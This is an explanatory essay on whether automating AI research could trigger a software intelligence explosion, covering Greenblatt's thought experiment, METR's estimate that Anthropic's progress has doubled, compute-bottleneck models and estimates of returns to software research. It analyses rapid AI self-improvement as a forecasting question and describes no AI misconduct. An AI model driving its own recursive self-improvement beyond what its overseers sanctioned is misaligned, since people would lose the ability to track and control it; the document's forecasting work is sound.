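All these methods require people to imagine far more research labour than any company has ever had. Greenblatt and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have explored the reverse case, in which a company has much less labour than usual. People may have better intuitions about that case, which may help them judge the effect of having more.

Greenblatt's version compares three companies. The number of chips varies so that each company does the same total computation over the whole period, equivalent to running 10 million Nvidia H100 chips for a year.

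| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | Median at a frontier AI company | Typical of a frontier company that has hired quickly | Among the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. To them, a calendar year feels like 50 years and the company's chips seem 50 times slower.

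Greenblatt guesses that the normal company could match the slow company's output in at most a tenth of the time. The automated company exceeds the normal company by the same factor in speed as the normal company exceeds the slow one, and by a larger factor in number of workers. He therefore expects the automated company to progress at least 10 times as fast as the normal company, and probably about 20 times as fast. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be crippled but the automated company would be only a little faster than today's companies has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at the level companies happen to have now.

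Greenblatt imagines aliens who have as much computing power as people but think 50 times more slowly and have only mediocre researchers. These aliens could ask how much faster research would go at a company staffed by faster thinkers. If they concluded that more speed would hardly help, they would be wrong, because the faster company would be like an ordinary human one.

One objection to his argument was that AI companies have developed their methods around the present ratio of people to chips. The slow company, with 625,000 chips for every researcher, would struggle in today's industry. If researchers had always been that scarce, the industry would have automated far more of its routine experiments and learned to spread training across many more chips. A company from such an industry would do better than the slow company, though nobody can say by how much. The same reasoning suggests that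 an automated company would at first fall short of its potential, and would improve as it reorganised around abundant labour.

Other critics doubted that a very large workforce would divide its work well. One thought a 10-fold speed-up more likely than 20-fold, because a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times each. Greenblatt agreed that the penalty could be severe but pointed out that it applies only to the number of workers, not to their speed. With an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would still be equivalent to about a 5-fold increase in speed, and the AIs would also be 50 times as fast.

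Another objection was that research depends on finding new ways to frame a problem, which current training methods may not teach. Greenblatt answered that this rejects the thought experiment's premise that the AIs are as good as the best human researchers. He conceded that the first AIs to automate research might be less flexible than people and make up for it with speed, knowledge and coordination. Such AIs could meet the definition of full automation and still produce less progress than the thought experiment suggests.

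The argument, like Greenblatt's formula, also assumes that every doubling of labour brings the same proportional gain. Leaving quality aside, the formula gives a factor of 11 between the slow and normal companies and 21 between the normal and automated ones, very close to his intuitive guesses. The two steps look alike because the formula's exponents are constant. If a shortage of compute makes each doubling bring a smaller gain than the one before, losing researchers would slow research more than adding them would speed it up, and the slow company would be a poor guide to the automated one.

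### Why faster coding is not equally faster progress

AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies, so forecasters can compare these estimates with experience. Most of the evidence concerns coding. The AI Futures Project reviewed it in August 2026 and found widely differing figures. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average speedup of 4 times. Greenblatt estimated 1.7 times for all labour in AI research, of which coding is only a part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, settled on 2 times for coding.

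Staff surveys give the highest figures, but there are good reasons to discount them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in its February risk report, objecting to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noting that people are poor at estimating such gains.

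The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

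Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding would overstate how much it speeds up research. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 8 times as fast. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 of the original time, and research goes about 1.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast programming, it would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

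The factor of 8 is close to one that Anthropic has reported. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if programming and other work must be done in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time, a company could at most double its output of useful code. An 8-fold increase therefore means either that much of the new code is worth less than the old, or that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, engineers might build and test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build.

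At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in April. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so counting it as four years of saved labour exaggerates its value. Researchers there also have many more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck.

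Besides code, algorithmic progress requires computing power for experiments and judgement about which experiments to run and which results to trust. Anthropic regards this judgement as the area where people still have an advantage, though a shrinking one. It selected 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, which left room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview in 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

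### How much faster a whole company has become

Evidence about a whole company's progress avoids these problems because it captures the combined result of all the work. The best available evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is advancing at about twice its historical rate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there.

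The evidence for the doubling comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

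METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also says the doubling could be misleading, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate general improvement, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

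The size of the acceleration surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Anthropic's risk report described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later concluded that the public version of that report understated the acceleration.

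METR's figure has to be converted before it can be compared with the estimates for full automation, which cover only software. Suppose compute supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and has kept contributing at the same rate. Software must then be improving 3 times as fast as before if the overall rate of progress has doubled, or 2.4 times as fast if it has risen by the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

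The bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, a speed-up of 2 at full automation, looks too low, because Anthropic may already have passed that with AI that mostly assists people. The speed-up at full automation could still be that low if METR's estimate is too high, or if discoveries become much harder to make before then. The evidence is less relevant to the top of the range, because nobody has observed AIs with the judgement of the best researchers.

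It also allows a rough check of the square-root formula. If software is improving 2.4 times as fast and experiment compute has grown no faster than before, the formula implies that AI has made research labour about 6 times (2.4²) as productive. That is between the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March and the 12-fold gain they reported in October. These self-reports therefore don't clearly contradict the formula, but they are so unreliable that they would fit a wide range of exponents.

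AI has already accelerated research, so part of the speed-up will come before full automation. Greenblatt expects the pace to rise continuously up to that point, and his factor of 15 compares the pace at full automation with that of humans working without AI. If software progress were already 5 times as fast as it would be without AI just before full automation, full automation would multiply its pace by only 3.

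Anthropic has also begun to track how much of the research AI performs. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regular figures on this, on the oversight of AI agents and on the use of compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

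These shares are hard to turn into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and all other work took as long as before, research labour would become only 1.35 times as productive. Most of the acceleration METR observed would then have to come from the larger share of work that people and AI do together. The percentages are also uncertain. Anthropic bases them on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

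In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, twice the 15,000 AI copies Greenblatt assumes for the company in his calculation. But his copies match the best human researchers and need no direction, whereas people at Anthropic still choose the problems and supervise the work.

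## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments hold progress back?

In Greenblatt's formula, each doubling of labour makes research 1.41 times as fast, however many researchers the company already has. Critics doubt that these gains could continue for long. Tom Davidson sets out their objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He rejects their conclusion but calls theirs the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress by improving its software, without more chips.

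Researchers can seldom tell by thought alone whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it, and that takes chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 500 experiments a week. If a million AIs replaced the researchers, they would have far more ideas but could still run only 500 experiments of the same size each week. Research would speed up at first, because the AIs would write cleaner code, drop bad ideas sooner and waste less computing time. Once they had removed the waste, a million might achieve little more than a few thousand. Each new discovery would also take more experiments than the last, because the easy ones come first, so progress would slow down if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

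### A speed limit, or none

Economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs, to describe this kind of problem. Here the output is the pace of research, R, and the inputs are research labour, L, and experiment compute, C. All three equal 1 before automation. Greenblatt uses the Cobb–Douglas form, R = L^a × C^(1−a), in which adding labour can speed up research without limit even if compute stays fixed. With a = 0.5, a hundred times the labour makes research 10 times as fast, and a million times the labour makes it 1,000 times as fast.

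A more general formula allows for one:

R = [aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and as ρ approaches 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas in the limit. Below 0 they are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is 1 for Cobb–Douglas and less than 1 for complements. The formula is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ is the same for any mix of inputs.

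If C stays at 1 and ρ is negative, R has an upper limit, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. At ρ = −0.4, for instance, 100,000 times the labour gives L^ρ = 0.01. R therefore approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ). With a = 0.5, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so more or better researchers could not make research more than 5.7 times as fast on the same chips.

The table shows this limit for several values of ρ, along with the speed-up from the 350-fold increase in labour that Greenblatt expects at full automation. It assumes a = 0.5 and no extra compute.

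| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 350 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 19 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 12 | 1,024 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 10 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Greenblatt's median requires software to improve at an average of about 8 times its normal pace over the year. Research would start at that pace if ρ is −0.2, but if ρ is −0.4, it could not exceed 5.7 times the normal pace without more chips. That limit rises in proportion to experiment compute, so if compute grew 3.5-fold over the year, the limit would reach 20 times the normal pace by the end.

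The weight on labour, a, matters about as much as ρ. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), an essay by Ho and Whitfill for Epoch AI, estimates it from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on each input should match how much progress depends on that input. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, so a is about one third. The limit at ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to 7.6. Even in the Cobb–Douglas case, 350 times the labour would make research only 7 times as fast, rather than 19. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a weight this low would also cut the returns to research to a third of the usual estimates, too low for progress to keep accelerating after the initial jump.

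Most forecasters of the first year choose a ρ of zero or slightly less. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought uses Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0), as does METR's simple model of AI timelines. The AI Futures Project uses a median of −0.15, with a plausible range that includes zero. Its forecaster Eli Lifland objects that Cobb–Douglas implies infinite compute would produce infinitely fast progress with the same staff. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, thinks this is less absurd than it sounds, and adds that the choice hardly affects his results because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in his simulations. With a = 0.5 and ten times the labour, Cobb–Douglas gives a speed-up of 3.2 and ρ = −0.15 gives 2.9. But the gap widens as labour grows, and at 350 times the labour the speed-ups are 19 and 10.

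### A number borrowed from factories

The best-known sceptical forecast comes from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think research needs both thought and data from experiments. Among the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about 3- to 4-fold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, though it does not show whether extra thought could replace compute.

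Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used one that the economists Oberfield and Raval had made for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That estimate was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Erdil and Barnett, complementarity that strong would make a software explosion end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett don't show how they reached this figure, and the limit on speed is not enough to produce it. At Greenblatt's baseline of 0.66 orders of magnitude a year, research at 4.5 times the normal pace would yield 3 orders of magnitude in a year. For progress to total less than one, discoveries would also have to become much harder to make during the year. Alternatively, they may be counting only the period in which progress accelerates, leaving out the fast but slowing progress that would follow.

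Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and AI tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. This was a fair point in early 2025, but it is weaker now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. They acknowledge that all their evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual, and they conclude only that a software explosion is unlikely.

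Davidson, replying for Forethought, first argues that factories are a weak comparison. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about 2, whereas forecasting the first year requires extrapolating to a change of several hundred-fold. Most of these studies also cover short periods. Economists find that labour can replace capital more easily over longer ones, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Human staff might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

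Factory studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone on a company's research staff were as good as its best researcher, rather than of median quality. Their median guess was 6 times faster. That speedup alone would exceed the limit at ρ = −0.4.

Davidson then works backwards from the cap on the speed-up to estimate ρ. The economic estimates he has heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and 100 times. To judge which caps are plausible, he asks what trillions of superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips. He expects large gains from smaller and better-designed experiments, as AI 2027's forecast does. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he concludes that ρ most likely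 lies between −0.2 and 0. This conclusion depends on his intuition about the cap, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the cap is low.

Davidson says the exact value of ρ within this range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The formula suggests it matters sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, research would go 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. Taking all this into account, Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least 5 orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. Greenblatt's median implies roughly even odds of a slightly larger gain from software, though he assumes the company can add chips.

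### What AI companies' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from AI companies themselves. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

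Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute that will achieve a given amount of research. The relation they estimate is:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 20% more of it per employee, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is about 2, whereas if they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58. If that is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not limit the speed of progress.

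They then considered that experiments may have to grow with the largest models to remain useful. This time they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest training runs, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like bus drivers and buses. A million extra researchers would then add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

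The two versions give opposite results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when they can replace one input with another. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a single frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Measured in experiments, companies were spending a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive, which is typical when buyers cannot do without it.

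Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to correct for two-way causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

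They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the bottom row is below the threshold of 1. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a limit of roughly 300, which is close to what the AI Futures Project assumes.

The frontier-scale estimates have a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of their equation and cancels out, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices and training compute.

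*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That puts the ratio of experiment to training compute at 9 to 1, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed 1 to 3. Their method uses only changes over time, so an error that was the same every year would not affect their estimate. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has drifted. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

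An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent acceleration. It would mean that labour and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. AI assistance could then not have contributed much to the acceleration unless the company had been short of labour or had become able to run more large experiments at once.

### If only large experiments are informative

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence on compute is mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

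The number of useful experiments a company can run depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. With OpenAI's ratio of 9 to 1, a company could run only nine experiments as large as its main training run. If experiments a hundredth of that size were informative, it could run 900, and at a thousandth of the size it could run 9,000. Some of Davidson's replies depend much more than others on how large experiments must be.

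Davidson's argument from efficiency fails if only large experiments are informative. He argues that compute matters because companies need it to run experiments, and that better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. This is true for test models of a fixed capability. But the company will also use the better software to train a more capable main model, and its test models will then have to be more capable too. If it could run nine frontier-scale experiments before the improvement, it can still run only nine afterwards. Whitfill and Wu make this point, and Chan and colleagues repeat it.

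Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that progress should have slowed if it depended on such experiments. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the ratio of labour to large experiments has probably changed much less over that decade than it would under full automation.

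A company can also keep its largest training runs the same size, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed only modest runs. If compute then grows 3.5-fold, the company can run 3.5 times as many full-scale experiments.

Smaller experiments would ease a shortage of computing power only if they were informative, and there is evidence that many are. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He found the same share for a limit of eight H100 chips.

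Among the algorithmic improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. The experiments behind even these improvements have therefore been shrinking relative to the training of leading models, so their rising compute needs don't clearly support the objection that a compute shortage would hold progress back.

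Barnett's count gives every improvement equal weight, but a few may matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits grew with scale. A small experiment would still have shown that the Transformer was better than the LSTM, though it would have greatly understated the difference. Small experiments are most likely to mislead about ideas that do worse than existing methods at small scale but better at large scale. Nobody knows how many good ideas are like this, because researchers would usually have discarded them.

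Choosing experiments better would still speed up progress even if every experiment had to be large. Suppose one in ten of a company's large experiments currently leads to a useful improvement. Researchers who could predict perfectly which ones would succeed could make progress ten times as fast with the same number of experiments. To go faster than that, they would need ideas that each led to larger improvements. Nobody can predict perfectly, so the gain from better selection would be smaller, but it might still be several-fold.

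Today's AI systems seem to have plenty of room to improve at designing experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent, replacing its graphics cards with eight much more powerful H100 chips. The resulting papers' average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that the agent's experiment design was the limiting factor.

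*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that METR found something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished less. A full-scale test in this contest takes only minutes, so a lack of large experiments is unlikely to explain why the agents stalled. Both results concern agents that are much weaker at research than the best people, and AIs with better judgement might run short of compute sooner.

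Finally, Davidson replies that some research needs few large experiments. For example, a company might improve its models through scaffolding, or by having them generate and check their own training data. The CES formula assumes that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or compute, but Davidson thinks AI research offers several separate routes to more capable systems, and that a company would take whichever made the best use of abundant labour.

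This reply also holds, as long as one route can produce a lot of progress by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case where it can't, in which two processes each use half the compute needed to build a model and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 suggest that some routes can produce quite a lot of progress, but the reinforcement learning behind those gains also uses a lot of compute, so such routes only partly avoid the shortage.

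If only near-frontier experiments were informative, choosing experiments better and doing research that needs little computing power might still make progress several times as fast, but a speed-up of 15 or 20 times would be hard to sustain. Barnett's data make it look unlikely that only near-frontier experiments are informative. A ρ slightly below zero seems more reasonable than either extreme, and with a = 0.5 it would lower Greenblatt's initial speed-up from 19 to about 10. The reduction would grow as the AIs improved and research labour increased further.

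### Measuring it directly

Recent theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI can replace human thought in research, but leaves shortages of experiment compute to future work. Companies' use of their chips offers some indirect evidence that extra labour is still useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. It would probably not divert chips to AI coders if extra labour were useless, although the share may have been tiny to begin with.

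Ho and Whitfill think that forecasters would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to do this at frontier scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests cheaper versions. A company could use AI researchers in place of people, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

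However, answers about a doubling would not help much in estimating ρ. With a = 0.5, doubling labour makes research 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, a difference no manager could detect. With 100 times the labour, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. A company can't vary its human staff that much, but it could give the same chips for experiments to 10 AI researchers and then to 1,000, and compare how fast research goes.

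## After the first jump, would progress speed up or slow down?

A company that automates its research gets an immediate speed-up, but the pace may change afterwards. Software improvements make the AI researchers better at their work or let them run on less computing power, so the same chips can do more research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Progress speeds up further if the first effect is stronger and slows down if the second is.

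In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two AIs then need 3 months to write six papers, and the four AIs that follow need 4.5 months to write eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

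If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 8 months. Progress keeps a constant pace if the number of papers needed doubles each time.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the cumulative amount of research doubles. In the example where progress slows down, the total number of papers has to triple for each doubling of software, so r is 1/log₂(3), or about 0.63. In the example where progress speeds up, r is 1.7.

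### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought uses a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth. Research input, I, combines labour, L, with experiment compute, C:

I = L^α × C^(1−α)

Software, S, then grows at a rate of

g = k × I^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The three exponents have separate jobs:

- α is the weight on labour, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula.
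- λ is the penalty for parallel work. Doubling research input makes software grow 2^λ times as fast.
- β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each time software doubles, the same research input produces growth that is 2^β times slower.

After full automation, AIs supply all the labour. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many parallel copies of an AI it is worth, so L rises in proportion to S. If compute stays fixed, the growth rate becomes

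g = constant × S^(λα − β)

A doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β), and the time until the next doubling by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden define p = λα and r = λα/β. Since β = p/r, each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. The size of p affects how quickly the pace changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

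The table uses their median values of 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ, so p is 0.3. They estimate that software normally doubles every 3 months, so with an initial eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The figures hold r constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 230 days | 13 years |
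| 1 | the same | 114 days | 342 days |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 98 days | 217 days |
| 2.5 | 12% shorter | 69 days | 95 days |

The formula gives infinitely good software after 335 days if r is 1.2 and after 97 days if r is 2.5. The simulation avoids this by lowering r as software approaches its limits.

Even if progress slowed after the first jump, it could still be fast. With r at 0.6, the company would get between 12 and 13 doublings in the first year, compared with 4 in a normal year, and research would still be going at 1.4 times its normal pace at the end of the year. Early in the year, the initial speed-up matters more than r. Raising r from 0.6 to 2.5 cuts the time needed for 10 doublings by a factor of about 3, but the time needed for 30 by a factor of about 50.

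The penalty for parallel work makes any speed-up or slowdown in progress more gradual. Eth and Davidson leave this penalty out of their illustration, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if r is 0.7. With the penalty included and p at 0.3, each doubling would take only 9% longer.

### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has observed AIs doing all the research, but r also describes research by people. Suppose the number of researchers grows exponentially while compute stays fixed. Software can grow at a steady rate only if the extra labour exactly offsets the rising difficulty, which requires p times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of software. The growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour is then p/β, which is r.

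In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors in the field doubled about every 13 months. Dividing the second doubling time by the first gives an r of 1.45.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tested more careful methods on several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency over time and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For the other fields, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors, which was too little to determine the model's parameters. They therefore started with a very wide distribution for r, centred on 1 with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it using each field's average rate.

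| Field | Efficiency data | Estimate of r | 90% range | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 255 measurements | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
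| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The range for chess follows from a standard error of 0.15. The range for SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, is the only one entirely above 1, but it is based on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues combined a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

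The chess engine Stockfish shows how far the simple ratio can be from r. Stockfish became 55% more efficient a year while testing grew by 23% a year. The ratio is therefore 2.4, almost three times the r of 0.83 estimated from the full series. The ratio equals r only once progress has settled into a steady rate. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year could sustain annual efficiency gains of only about 19%, so the model implies that Stockfish's progress was slowing.

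Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work, gives chess more weight than the other fields and treats it as weak evidence against acceleration. It also notes that the computer vision data measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Neither measures how efficiently an AI runs, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. Overall, Epoch AI considered an r above 1 very plausible for software, but did not consider the data strong evidence that software alone could sustain accelerating growth.

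Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, using papers on natural language processing as the measure of research. Their central estimate was higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, but the range was again wide.

Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

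### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times to get a value for the moment of full automation.

| Step | Change | r | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | | 1.4 | estimated from data |
| Efficient training also gives better models | × 2 | 2.8 | judgement, between estimates of 1.7 and 2.5 |
| Post-training improves too | × 1.45 | 4 | judgement |
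| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | judgement |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | two measured rates, and a judgement about why they differ |
| Returns fall before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | calculated from a guess about the limits of software |

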